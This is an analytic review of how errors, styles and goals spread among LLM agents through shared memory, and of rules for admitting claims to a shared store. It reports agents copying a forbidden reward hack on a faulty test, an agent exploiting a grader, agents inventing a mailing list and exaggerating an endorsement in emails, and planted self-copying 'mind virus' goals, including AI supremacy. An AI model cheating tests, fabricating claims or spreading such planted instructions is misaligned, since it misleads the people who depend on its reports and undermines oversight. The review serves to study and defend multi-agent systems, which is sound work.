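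The test also didn't include errors that agents share because they run on the same model. If five agents misread five different emails in the same way, their records have no common parent for CAMA to find.

A system can also make the reverse mistake and discard independent evidence. Shao and colleagues instructed models to use only the earliest report from each source. When a source's reports were independent, the instruction moved the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been almost exactly right, by a root mean square of about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case, but the instruction improved its answers when the reports from each source always agreed.

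## How far an error spreads through a population of agents

A false majority forms only if agents keep copying a false claim back into the store. How fast it forms depends on how many agents find the claim, believe it and write it down again. An example with invented numbers shows how these three factors combine.

### A store and a chain

Suppose that 50 agents share a store containing one false record. In a given week, each agent has a 20% chance of retrieving the record and, having read it, a 90% chance of adopting the claim. The expected number of adopters is

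50 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 9

If 30% of the adopters write the claim back, they add

9 × 0.3 = 2.7 new records

Each record therefore produces more than one copy on average, so the number of copies grows, at least at first. If fewer than one in nine adopters wrote the claim back, each record would produce less than one.

Even then, the error could keep spreading, because a record stays in the store until someone removes it, whereas people with flu stop infecting others when they recover. If the chances stay the same every week and there is no copying, an agent has an 82% chance of not adopting the claim in one week and a 45% chance of not adopting it in four (0.82⁴). About 27 of the 50 agents would have adopted it after four weeks.

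A reworded copy of an error may turn up in searches that missed the original. Near-identical copies turn up in the same searches as the original, so they reach few new agents and mostly create a false majority for agents that would have found the claim anyway.

Very different outcomes can also produce the same average of nine. If the agents do unrelated jobs, roughly nine will adopt the claim in a typical week. If they all send the same query, either all of them retrieve the record or none do, so all 45 adopt the claim in one week out of five and none do in the other four.

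In a chain, each agent hears only from the one before it. If half of all errors survive each hop, the second agent adopts the error with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/4 and the fourth with probability 1/8. These probabilities never add up to more than one, so the error gains at most one adopter on average, however long the chain. A shared store spreads the error to more agents because every reader gets the original sentence directly, but the comparison depends on how many errors survive each hop. If 95% survived, a very long chain would have about 19 adopters on average (0.95/0.05).

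### Factual errors passed on in messages

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, used a more detailed model for agents that exchange messages in rounds. The chance that an agent holds an error in the next round is

(1 − δ)s + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…]

Here s is the chance that the agent holds the error now, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the chances for the agents whose messages it reads. In each round, an agent that holds the error drops it with probability δ, and each colleague that holds the error passes it on with probability β. If β is 0.5 and three colleagues hold the error, an agent without it will adopt it with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The model treats the three colleagues' influences as independent, even if two of them copied the error from the third.

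A rare error grows if βρ > δ, where ρ measures how tightly the agents are connected. For six agents with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the outcome depends on who exchanges messages with whom. If they all read one another's messages, ρ is 5 and βρ is 1.0, so the error spreads. If five of them exchange messages only with the sixth, ρ is √5 and βρ is about 0.45, so the error dies out.

The researchers tested how errors spread in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with an agent assigned to review the work.

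The notice had an advantage, though, because models learn to treat their instructions as authoritative. Xie and colleagues found that false claims corrupted the final result far more often when they looked official. A bare false claim inserted as an ordinary message did so in fewer than 12% of tasks in all but one combination of framework and task. Claims presented as company policy or as verified by an administrator corrupted 85% to 100% of results in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth.

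How far an error spread also depended on the position of the agent that first held it. In two frameworks where a manager coordinates the workers, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. A shared store removes much of this protection because all the agents read from it. A worker with permission to write to the store can put an error in front of every agent, which only the manager could do before.

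Xie and colleagues also argue that an error becomes harder to reverse as work builds on it. They base this on how much contaminated work had accumulated when they intervened, which was about one round for early interventions and about four for late ones. These figures measure how much there was to correct, but not whether the agents resisted correction.

#### Errors that change form

An error in a chain can also become harder to recognise. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that wrote reports from company filings. A researcher agent extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into an article, and a reviewer checked the article for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 of the researcher agent's figures. In their example, a company's costs change from $63.1 billion to $71.2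 billion, the analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%, the writer attributes it to supply chains, and the reviewer praises the reasoning.

With no checks, 60.7% of the altered figures reached the final report. By the experimenters' counts, the analyst passed on about 95% of the altered figures it received, the writer 71% and the reviewer 92%. The writer had only 300 to 500 words, so it probably left some out without noticing they were wrong.

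GPT-4o, asked to flag suspicious claims without seeing the correct figures, caught 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's notes but only 50.9% in the final report. Singh and Pawar conclude that passing through the chain made the errors harder to spot. That may be partly true, but GPT-4o can't flag a figure that was left out of the report, so the lower detection rate probably exaggerates the effect.

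When software compared the figures with the correct ones at every handoff and passed on corrections, only 16.2% of the errors remained. A single check at the end left 58.4%, but the comparison is hardly fair, because no agent came after the final check to correct any errors it reported.

#### When a majority corrects an error

Agents that can answer one another might do better than agents in a chain. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among three agents on questions about common sense, morality and general knowledge. One, two or all three agents first read a short false passage relevant to the question. None had instructions to deceive. The study compared each debate with a vote among three copies of the same model that had read the same material but never spoke to one another.

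With one misinformed agent, debating was never significantly better than voting without debate. On moral questions it was worse for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debaters voted. Two agents with the right answer can outvote the misinformed one without debating, and debate gives it a chance to persuade them.

When most of the agents were misinformed, debate raised the accuracy of two of the three models by up to 24 points over a vote without debate. The third model improved on only some tasks. Even after debating, three agents that had all read the false passage were 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had never seen it.

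Even when a majority got the group's answer right, it often failed to persuade the misinformed agents. In debates among five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Becker and colleagues' agents saved nothing after the debates, but in a system with a shared store, an agent that lost the vote could still write down its false claim, and a later reader would not see that the group had rejected it.

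The misinformed agents were no more persuasive than other agents that disagreed with the group, but they disagreed more often, and they had more influence when they spoke last. In some tests, true information spread more easily than false information. On the common-sense questions, one agent with a helpful true passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement that three did, while one misinformed agent did about a quarter of the damage that three did.

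### A style passed on through stored work

In *Memory Contagion*, a preference for long answers spread through a memory store that contained no false claims. For each task, one agent wrote four answers, and an evaluator biased towards length chose which one to store. The paper then measured the difference in behaviour between an agent that retrieved these answers and one with an unbiased store.

The difference was 13.2 for an older DeepSeek model. It fell by 84%, to 2.0, when a model summarised the stored answers first, which makes sense because summaries are short. Summarising doesn't weaken a false fact in the same way, because a summary may keep the fact and drop the doubt about it, as happened with the upload limit.

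A newer DeepSeek model showed no effect in three runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none in a single exploratory run. Newer models may be better at ignoring the length of an example. But the bias in the store was also weak, since the answers chosen for length averaged 298 words, compared with 290 for the others. A store full of very long answers might still influence the newer models.

The paper also tested a preference for phrases that sound authoritative, such as "studies show". This preference did not spread in any of the 15 controlled runs. In some runs, the evaluator had given all the candidate answers similar scores, so the store may have contained little bias to pass on.

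### Goals that ask to be copied

The write-back rate in the simple model would be much higher if a record included instructions to copy it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested goals that come with such instructions. Six agents worked on a programming project, each with its own memory file. One was instead assigned to convert the others by direct message to a cause such as whale conservation, AI welfare or AI supremacy over people. Another model had rewritten these assignments over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best.

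At the end, the researchers warned the agents that their context was about to disappear and told them to save what mattered to them. A model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted an agent as converted only if its file scored 3, which meant it clearly advocated the cause. In one run, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped their work and planned software for translating whale calls, and their memory files contained detailed specifications for it.

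The shape of the network strongly affected how far the goals spread. They spread well when the first agent could message everyone, but when it could reach only one colleague, who then had to convert the rest, the goals rarely got past that colleague.

Harmless causes generally spread across models. The cause of AI supremacy spread among agents on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but failed completely with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

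In another experiment, agents met in pairs, and the researchers wiped their contexts between meetings, so a goal could survive only in an agent's files. Some goals lasted for ten hops, but many changed along the way. A message about depending on American technology turned into one about depending on the Linux operating system. The versions that lasted best told each agent to pass on the text word for word.

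The spread of a message also depended on where agents saved it. The researchers tested messages that told agents to perform an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency, and to pass the message on. Most converted agents saved the message in a file that the software loads at the start of every session, and they converted the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved it in an ordinary file converted the next agent only 17% of the time, and they usually failed because they didn't bring the message up. In terms of the simple model, loading a file automatically raises the chance of retrieval to 100%.

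More capable models were not always more resistant to these messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly so, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about self-spreading ideas protected agents almost completely. When more than 150 new messages were then tried against Haiku agents that had the warning, none got further than one agent.

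A warning may work less well against an ordinary factual error, which contains no suspicious request to be copied. Becker and colleagues tested a similar warning, telling agents that their extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning improved accuracy under voting by up to 18 points, recovering only part of the accuracy lost because of the passage.

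Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched for real cases on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. In posts up to 18 March 2026, they found about 2,000 attempts by about 400 accounts to start something like a mind virus. Nearly all the apparent successes came from a few accounts that posted the same thing repeatedly. In the clearest case, seven synchronised accounts asked agents to post in a particular forum and to repeat the request. Some agents obeyed, but activity died down soon after the seven accounts stopped. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted a little longer, possibly because people had also taken an interest in it.

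The search began with phrases such as "you must share", so it would have missed a false claim that agents repeated without being told to. It also covered only what agents posted, which may differ from what they saved.

### Cheating learned from colleagues

Agents can learn from a shared record of past work which rules they can break without consequence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass only by writing code that produced the answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated this way.

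Agents working in teams could open a file that listed their colleagues' latest code and marked each entry as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An accepted cheat showed agents how to cheat and implied that cheating was allowed. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Rejecting an entry is therefore not enough to stop cheating from spreading if other agents can still read it.

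Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen one.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

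The planted cheater had six neighbours, but 11% of a network is more than 20 agents, so some of the cheating must have started elsewhere. Agents sometimes cheated after seeing only honest colleagues fail the test, which may explain some of the rest. As in the human experiments on conversation networks, the effect of the network's shape was unclear. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with scattered links and 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference.

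Written notes hardly passed on the habit of cheating. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Agents may therefore pick up a habit from a store of past work but not from a store of written lessons.

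Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a similar case without a planted cheater, a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. Every agent could read a library of the successful submissions. One agent found a way to exploit the grading system, and the exploit spread through the library and later by direct message. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it to keep up. Others objected without being prompted by people.

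### The contact list that never existed

The best-documented false belief among working agents comes from AI Village, a public experiment run by the research initiative AI Digest. In the experiment, agents built on different companies' models pursue a common goal for days or weeks. They share a group chat and online documents, and each keeps its own memory file. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that an agent adds to this file as it works and summarises it when it gets too long.

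In one project, four agents had to organise an event in San Francisco. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list.

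The project's timeline, published by AI Digest, records that the agents kept mentioning a list they had supposedly compiled. o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that were not there. Several users told the agents that the list had never existed. Eventually the organisers wrote to the agents that one of them had probably made up the list and that they had all then recorded it in their memories.

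This claim met all four conditions for an established memory. It persisted, other agents retrieved it, they stated it as fact, and days of work depended on it. The empty file probably helped, because an agent that searched for the list would have found a document with the right name.

In its own review, quoted in Carrigan's (2026) *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, AI Digest blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the belief to every agent and wasting more than eight hours. That is plausible, but nobody reran the project without the memory files or the empty document, either of which could also have kept the search going.

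Another incident at AI Village looks more like a human memory error. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 told the group chat that a reader had left a philosophical comment on its blog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later announced that it would reply to the comment on its own blog, and said it had mentioned this comment earlier. Sonnet had mistaken Opus's experience for its own, much as a witness picks up a detail from someone else. But Sonnet could search its blog, and when it found no such comment, it reported the discrepancy.

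Claims at AI Village have also become more exaggerated as agents reused them. Kozobarich describes how agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and Heifer International politely declined. The agents treated the reply as an endorsement and saved it in memory to use in later emails. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million people. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that GPT-5's seven emails showed the same pattern, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven were truthful.

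### Shared memory or only conversation

Only some of these findings involve anything that a later agent could read in a common store.

| What spread | How it reached other agents | Did it last beyond the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated notice | Messages | Not tested |
| Altered company figures | Reports handed down a chain | Not tested |
| Answers from false passages | Debate | Not tested |
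| Preference for long answers | Stored answers | Yes, in one of three models |
| Causes such as whale conservation | Messages, then each agent's own files | Yes |
| Cheating on a faulty test | A shared file of recent work | Barely, through written notes |
| Invented contact list | Chat, shared documents and each agent's own memory | Yes, for days |

Only two laboratory results in the table, the length preference and the cheating, depend on agents reading a shared collection of work, and neither concerns a false fact. The evidence on false facts comes from conversations and from one uncontrolled case at AI Village. None of the experiments measured retrieval, adoption and write-back in the same store, so no measured values can replace the invented 20%, 90% and 30%.

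The conversation experiments are most useful for estimating adoption. They are little help in estimating retrieval, because an agent in a debate sees every message, while an agent using a large store may never retrieve a particular record. Estimates for a store based on these experiments could therefore overstate how many agents an error reaches in a day. They could also understate how many it reaches in a year, because a debate ends after a few rounds but the record stays in the store.

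## Deciding which claims may enter a shared store

A false record can mislead any agent that retrieves it, and it stays in the store until someone removes it. A store can prevent this by refusing the claim at admission, so that no agent can retrieve it. Admitting the claim with a warning may not be enough, since warnings about an unreliable partner didn't stop people from adopting the partner's mistakes.

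The software has to decide whether to admit a claim without knowing whether it is true. If an agent proposes the record "The warehouse is closing", the software can check the sentence, the sources the agent cites and the records already in the store, but it can't check the warehouse itself.

### The choices open to a rule

Suppose the agent has read one email about the warehouse. An admission rule could do one of four things:

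- **Admit** the claim, so that every agent can retrieve it.
- **Ask for evidence**, and decide after someone has phoned the warehouse, for example.
- **Keep the claim private**, so that the agent can use it in its own work but other agents can't retrieve it.
- **Abstain** from judging it, perhaps because an equally good source contradicts it.

Only the first choice changes the shared store. The other three differ in what should happen next, so they are worth distinguishing only if someone follows them up.

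Some systems can only accept or reject a claim. In *Learning to Share* (2026), a small language model accepts or rejects each step of an agent's work based on whether it seems useful to other teams. Usefulness is a poor guide to truth, since the 10 MB limit was useful to the sign-up agent even though it was a guess. *AgentMemGate* (2026) addresses speculation that enters memory as fact, and notes that two earlier filters could not defer a claim until more was known. For example, if someone plans to move house in May, a system could wait to record the move until June, when an agent can find out whether it happened.

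*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes evidence found by checking the world from evidence found by asking the user. A website can show whether a restaurant is open, but only the user can say what "make it like last time" meant. The researchers tested four models on 70 short cases in which the right choice was to save a claim, use it once, check it or ask about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in 81% of cases when it had to name the choice, but in only 53% when it had to call the matching tool. Gemma4-E4B fell from 63% to 16%, and called the tool for saving to memory in 41 of the 70 cases. The two versions also had different instructions, which may explain part of the gap, but a model's stated policy on what to remember is still weak evidence of what it will save.

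The best rule may also depend on the type of claim. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) tested several factors for deciding what a single agent should remember, and the type of content mattered most. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) recommends a separate confidence threshold for each type when unsupported claims are concentrated in one type. For instance, a store might accept an agent's report of its own actions more readily than the agent's explanation of why something failed.

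### A test with a working team

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, by Xiaoyang Li and colleagues, introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, which compares admission rules by running a team of agents under each one. Six agents share a store for six rounds. In each round, they read the store and any documents assigned to them, then propose one-sentence claims. They must cite the documents that support each claim and name any shared record they relied on. If the rule admits a claim, every agent can retrieve it from the next round on.

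The researchers wrote the scenarios, so they know which claims are true and which documents are copies. In one scenario, two agents receive web pages that name different people, Petra Kyle and Maro Dain, as the new head of a county board. Two rounds later, another agent receives a document from an official register confirming that Kyle is the new head. The people and the county are fictional, so no model can know the answer from its training.

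The store logs every read and write. At the end, a separate model instance, called the consumer, answers a question using only the store. The researchers ran 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 5. Each run used the same model for the agents and the consumer.

When the store contained one false record on the subject and no true one, the consumer asserted the falsehood 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The models had been told that the records were "vetted beliefs" and that they should use nothing else, so this result doesn't show that they are unusually gullible. They also correctly answered "unknown" whenever the rule had admitted nothing. But the consumer provided no further check on the records, so any protection against false ones had to come from the admission rule.

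A true record in the store helped considerably. With one true and one false record, the consumer gave only the false answer in 24 of 160 cases (15%) and both answers in 46 (29%). Qwen mentioned the false answer in 60% of its cases and Claude in 16%. All these cases came from scenarios like the one about the county board, in which a later document confirms the truth, so a true record might help less without that confirmation.

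### How the rules compared

The table gives the range across the four models. The last column counts only configurations in which the truth was available to the agents.

| Rule | When it admits a claim | Consumer gives false answer | Consumer gives true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit all | Always | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 34–45% | 62–77% |
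| Model as judge | A model with the same information approves it | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independence vote | Two cited sources support it after software has merged near-copies | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type gate | A recent document of an authoritative type supports it and nothing contradicts it | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The majority vote was hardly better than admitting everything. With Llama, it rejected 89% of the false claims, mostly because the agents had cited no source for them, yet the consumer gave the false answer about as often as before. Agents proposed the same falsehood repeatedly, and admitting it once was enough for every reader to see it, so a rule's refusal rate can make it look much safer than it is.

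Each judge ran on the same model as the agents. Qwen's judge approved every claim in the 60 basic configurations. Claude's judge was stricter but no better at telling true claims from false ones: it admitted 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones. Llama's judge admitted 32% or 33% of each. This is unsurprising because a false claim in these scenarios comes with a document that supports it, and the judge has no other evidence to check.

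The researchers also tested the judges on 400 fixed cases. Claude admitted 8% of the claims it should have held back, compared with 23% to 29% for the smaller models, but it kept more than half of all claims private. Two simple statistical models trained on similar cases made the intended decision about 65% of the time, while the best handwritten rule did so 37% of the time. Better rules therefore seem possible. The intended policy was to admit a claim only if it had two independent sources, so the figures measure how well a method applies that policy rather than how well it detects falsehoods.

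The independence vote is based on the argument that copies add no evidence. It kept out most false claims, but it also rejected 87% to 95% of the true ones. In the 60 basic configurations, it admitted no claims with any model. The rule counted only the sources cited with a particular claim, and any document that corroborated the claim went to a different agent, so two agents that each cited one good source never satisfied it. A version that combined evidence from different agents might admit more true claims, but the benchmark doesn't test one.

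The source-type gate did best. With it, the consumer answered correctly about as often as with the majority vote and gave far fewer false answers. But the consumer answered nothing correctly in scenarios without an official document, even when an ordinary web page contained the correct answer.

### Rewording and official labels

Forty of the 100 configurations give one agent two documents at once. In thirty of them, the second document repeats a false claim word for word, rewords it, or rewords it and is labelled as a register document. These configurations show where each rule fails.

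| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy with official label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit all | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Model as judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Independence vote | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Source-type gate | 0% | 0% | 70% |

*How often the consumer gave the false answer, averaged over the four models.*

The independence vote identified copies by their wording, so it counted a paraphrase as a second source. Every false claim it admitted across the 100 configurations came with a reworded copy. The gate did not use wording, but it took the label as given.

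All of the gate's mistakes came from the ten configurations with the false official label. Its overall error rate of 6% to 9% therefore depends on how often the researchers chose to put a falsehood in an official-looking document. A company whose official documents are often out of date would probably have a higher error rate, and one whose agents rarely see an official document would get few answers.

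Asking agents to declare what they relied on was not a dependable alternative to comparing texts. In the basic configurations, Qwen's agents never named a shared record as the basis for a claim, although they were instructed to. *MemCo* (2026) avoids one kind of repetition without either method, by counting a pattern as one vote toward sharing per episode of work, however often it appears in that episode. This prevents one busy agent from outvoting the others, but it doesn't help if two episodes rely on the same bad document.

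#### What perfect knowledge of copying achieves

The researchers then gave the independence vote the true list of which documents were copies, which no real system has. They ran it with Qwen and Claude, and added configurations in which the copied claim was true and others in which two independent documents agreed on a false claim.

With this information, the rule never counted a paraphrase as a second source, and it rejected every claim supported only by a copy, including the true ones. When the second document was independent, the rule admitted 19 of 20 false claims and 18 of 20 true ones.

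A rule can use records of who copied whom to count the separate pieces of evidence for a claim, but not to determine whether that evidence is correct. Two agents can phone two different employees, neither of whom has heard that the closure has been cancelled. A claim can also be true even if the only other document that mentions it is a copy.

These configurations understate the value of independence, though, because the researchers wrote equal numbers of true and false claims with independent support. Outside a test, two unconnected sources should agree on the truth more often than on the same falsehood. Independent agreement therefore remains evidence, but a rule that treats it as proof will admit some errors.

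#### Who writes the label

A filter that judges claims by their source is only as reliable as the process that labels the sources. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes software that sits between the agents and the store, assigns the source type itself, and rejects any record in which an agent has tried to fill in that field. Evidence from a database scores 0.90, output from a tool 0.85, a document 0.75 and an agent's bare claim 0.30. Evidence without a cryptographic signature scores 0.10, and the software rejects a claim whose signature is invalid or has expired.

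When two records conflict, the software averages this evidence score with scores for how recent the claim is and how often the agent has been right on similar subjects. If the averages differ by less than 0.05, it keeps both records. Suppose two agents with equal track records give different closing dates on the same day. If one cites a database and the other gives no evidence, the averages differ by (0.90 − 0.30)/3 = 0.20, and the software keeps the date from the database. If the other agent instead cites a tool's output, the difference is (0.90 − 0.85)/3 ≈ 0.02, so the older record stays in use and the software stores the new one as a pending alternative.

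On a set of questions with conflicting web sources, this method chose a wrong answer over an available right one in 3.9% of the cases it decided, compared with 12.2% for always keeping the newest record. But it decided only 21% of all cases, while keeping the newest record decided 89%. Jlassi and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with a valid signing key can misdescribe a source. Their design stops an agent from promoting its own guess to a database record, but it can't detect a mistake in the database itself.

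### Mem0 and A-MemGuard

The researchers also tested parts of two published systems in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark. They replaced the plain store with Mem0 and admitted every claim. Mem0 merged many repeated claims, including 86% of those from Llama's agents, but the consumer still gave false answers about as often, at 32% to 51% compared with 32% to 47% for the plain store.

Mem0 compares each new fact only with similar memories, according to Chhikara and colleagues. A second copy of a falsehood therefore shows up as a duplicate, but nothing marks the first copy as false. With the source-type gate in front of Mem0, false answers fell to between 6% and 9%, the same as with the gate in front of the plain store.

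A-MemGuard is a defence against memories planted by attackers. Its consistency check examines a claim together with its cited sources and the five most similar shared records. It rejected almost none of the false claims from three of the models and 18% of those from Llama. With Claude's agents, it kept about half of all claims private, but none of the false ones. The false claims agreed with their sources, and a consistency check can establish only that agreement. The scenarios contained misinformation but no attacks, so these results don't count against using A-MemGuard for its original purpose.

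### Whether the loop creates falsehoods

An agent that reads a store can write back what it finds, and this loop may produce many of the false records. To test this, the researchers ran the admit-all rule twice on the 60 basic configurations. In the second run, the agents could write to the store but not read it. The consumer could read the store in both runs.

| | Claude, agents read store | Claude, agents can't read | Qwen, agents read store | Qwen, agents can't read |
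|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per configuration | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False claims proposed per configuration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False records written in total | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Consumer gives false answer | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

Without access to the store, Claude's agents made about a quarter as many claims. Nearly all the missing claims were true or asserted neither answer, and the number of false records hardly changed. False answers fell by only two or three configurations out of 60 for each model, which is too few to mean much.

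In this experiment, the falsehoods came from the documents, and the loop mostly added comments on what the store already contained. A developer with such a system would gain more by checking incoming documents than by stopping agents from reading each other's records.

But the scenarios leave few other ways for a falsehood to arise, because they supply the false claims ready-made, and the agents write single sentences and never have to condense ten notes into one. A summary that drops the word "probably" can turn an honest guess into a false record, and the contact list at AI Village didn't come from any document. An experiment without these steps can't rule them out as sources of error.

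Repetition also affects the admit-all rule least, because that rule accepts a false claim the first time it appears. Under a rule that counts supporters, a few copies of a claim could push it over the threshold, but the researchers say they have not tested this.

Repetition may also affect readers. When the store held one true record and at least three false ones, the consumer gave only the false answer 42% of the time, up from 15% with a single false record. The 42% figure comes from only 24 cases, but it suggests that the loop could do harm by repeating false claims until they outnumber true ones, even if it never invents any.

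### What it costs to send claims for review

When a rule can't separate true claims from false ones, the difficult cases can go to a person. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) built GovMem around this option. It first groups similar observations by what they depend on, such as a shared prompt, tool or earlier event, so that related observations don't count as separate votes. It then looks for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies, before admitting it, rejecting it or sending it to a reviewer.

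The researchers tested GovMem on 120 possible memories taken from the records of their own project. People had judged 67 of these safe to store. To count as safe, a memory had to be true, have a clear scope, and be unlikely to mislead a later agent.

| Rule | Admitted automatically | Sent to a person | Unsafe share of those admitted | Safe memories admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count sources and check scope | 105 | 5 | 37.1% | 98.5% |
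| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 45 | 9.7% | 97.0% |
| Review everything with related evidence | 61 | 59 | 3.3% | 88.1% |
| GovMem | 31 | 83 | 3.2% | 44.8% |

GovMem cut the unsafe share of admitted memories from 37.1% to 3.2%, but sent 69% of the candidates to a person for review. A much simpler rule, which sends a claim for review whenever its evidence isn't independent, reached 3.3%. It admitted 61 memories, two of them unsafe, while GovMem admitted 31, one of them unsafe. The simpler rule therefore admitted almost twice as many safe memories, and it needed fewer reviews, so on these figures it is the better choice. Qi and colleagues say that GovMem may still be preferable where a company needs a detailed record of each decision.

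Even GovMem's low figure is uncertain. On the 35 candidates that the researchers held back for a final test, the unsafe share was 11.1%, with an error range of 0% to 37.5%.

The simpler review rule also ran in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, which had no reviewer, so claims sent for review stayed out of the store. The consumer found the true answer only 13% to 17% of the time. The rule's good results in Qi and colleagues' test therefore depend on someone doing the reviews.

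#### Candidates from other projects

Qi and colleagues then selected 133 difficult candidates from the public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Eleven had passed an automatic check for verified claims, 72 had been admitted by GovMem's method but already looked suspicious, and 50 were borderline.

Human reviewers judged none of the 133 claims safe to admit automatically. They rejected 114, including all eleven that had passed the check, and left 19 for further review. Many of the supposedly verified claims rested on standard output from testing software, which the check had wrongly counted as proof. Others were lists of files, or an agent's account of a repair that had failed. Much of this material was useless to anyone working on a different problem, rather than false.

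The result of zero out of 133 shows that an automatic check can look reliable until people examine what it has approved. It isn't an estimate of how often ordinary memories are safe, because the researchers picked these cases as likely to cause trouble.

The human reviewers also found the task difficult, and two of them gave the same verdict on only 59% of the cases before they resolved their differences. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a claim or keep it for review, and they never both chose to admit a claim. A company that relies on human review should expect reviewers to be consistently cautious but to disagree often about individual claims. Qi and colleagues also prepared a test of whether wrongly admitted memories harm later work, but had not run it.

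#### Sharing the work among users

Reviewing takes less work if each review serves many readers. In Jiang, Bai and colleagues' *PerMIT* (2026), users or their agents confirm the exact text of a shared record before using it for a particular purpose. Once enough different identities have confirmed it, later users can skip the check. If someone objects, the software flags the record and a panel of later users decides whether to remove it.

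In a simulation with 120 users, each user needed 38% fewer confirmations than they would have alone. The researchers also submitted 12 records containing hidden instructions to communities of agents, and none of the records received the ten confirmations required.

The protection depends on reviewers making different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. Jiang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the risk rises when reviewers' mistakes are correlated, and they recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. In their own communities, however, one model family explored the tasks, wrote the records and reviewed them.

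Hidden instructions are easier to recognise as suspicious than ordinary factual errors. Jiang and colleagues state that in their system, "Trust denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness." A record confirmed by ten reviewers may still be wrong if none of them had the document that contradicts it.

### Leaving the decision to the reader

Because every strict rule excludes some true claims, some developers admit nearly everything and decide later. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) keeps every observation, including values that later ones replace. When a question arrives, the system searches the store and follows a fixed procedure. If the question could refer to two companies with similar names, it asks which one the user means. If the store has no current answer, it declines to answer. Otherwise it answers, and mentions the earlier value if it has changed.

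On 310 questions about invented sales accounts, DISCERN declined to answer 91% of those that couldn't be answered from the store, and wrongly declined 3% of the rest. The next best system on a combined measure declined 73% and 4%, respectively. DISCERN was slightly worse than several simpler systems at giving the latest value after a change (90% correct, against up to 97.5%).

This approach works well for ambiguity and change because both leave visible signs in the store. An uncontested false record names one company and has one current value, so there is no sign that it is false, and DISCERN's procedure leads to a confident answer, just as the consumer's instructions did in the benchmark.

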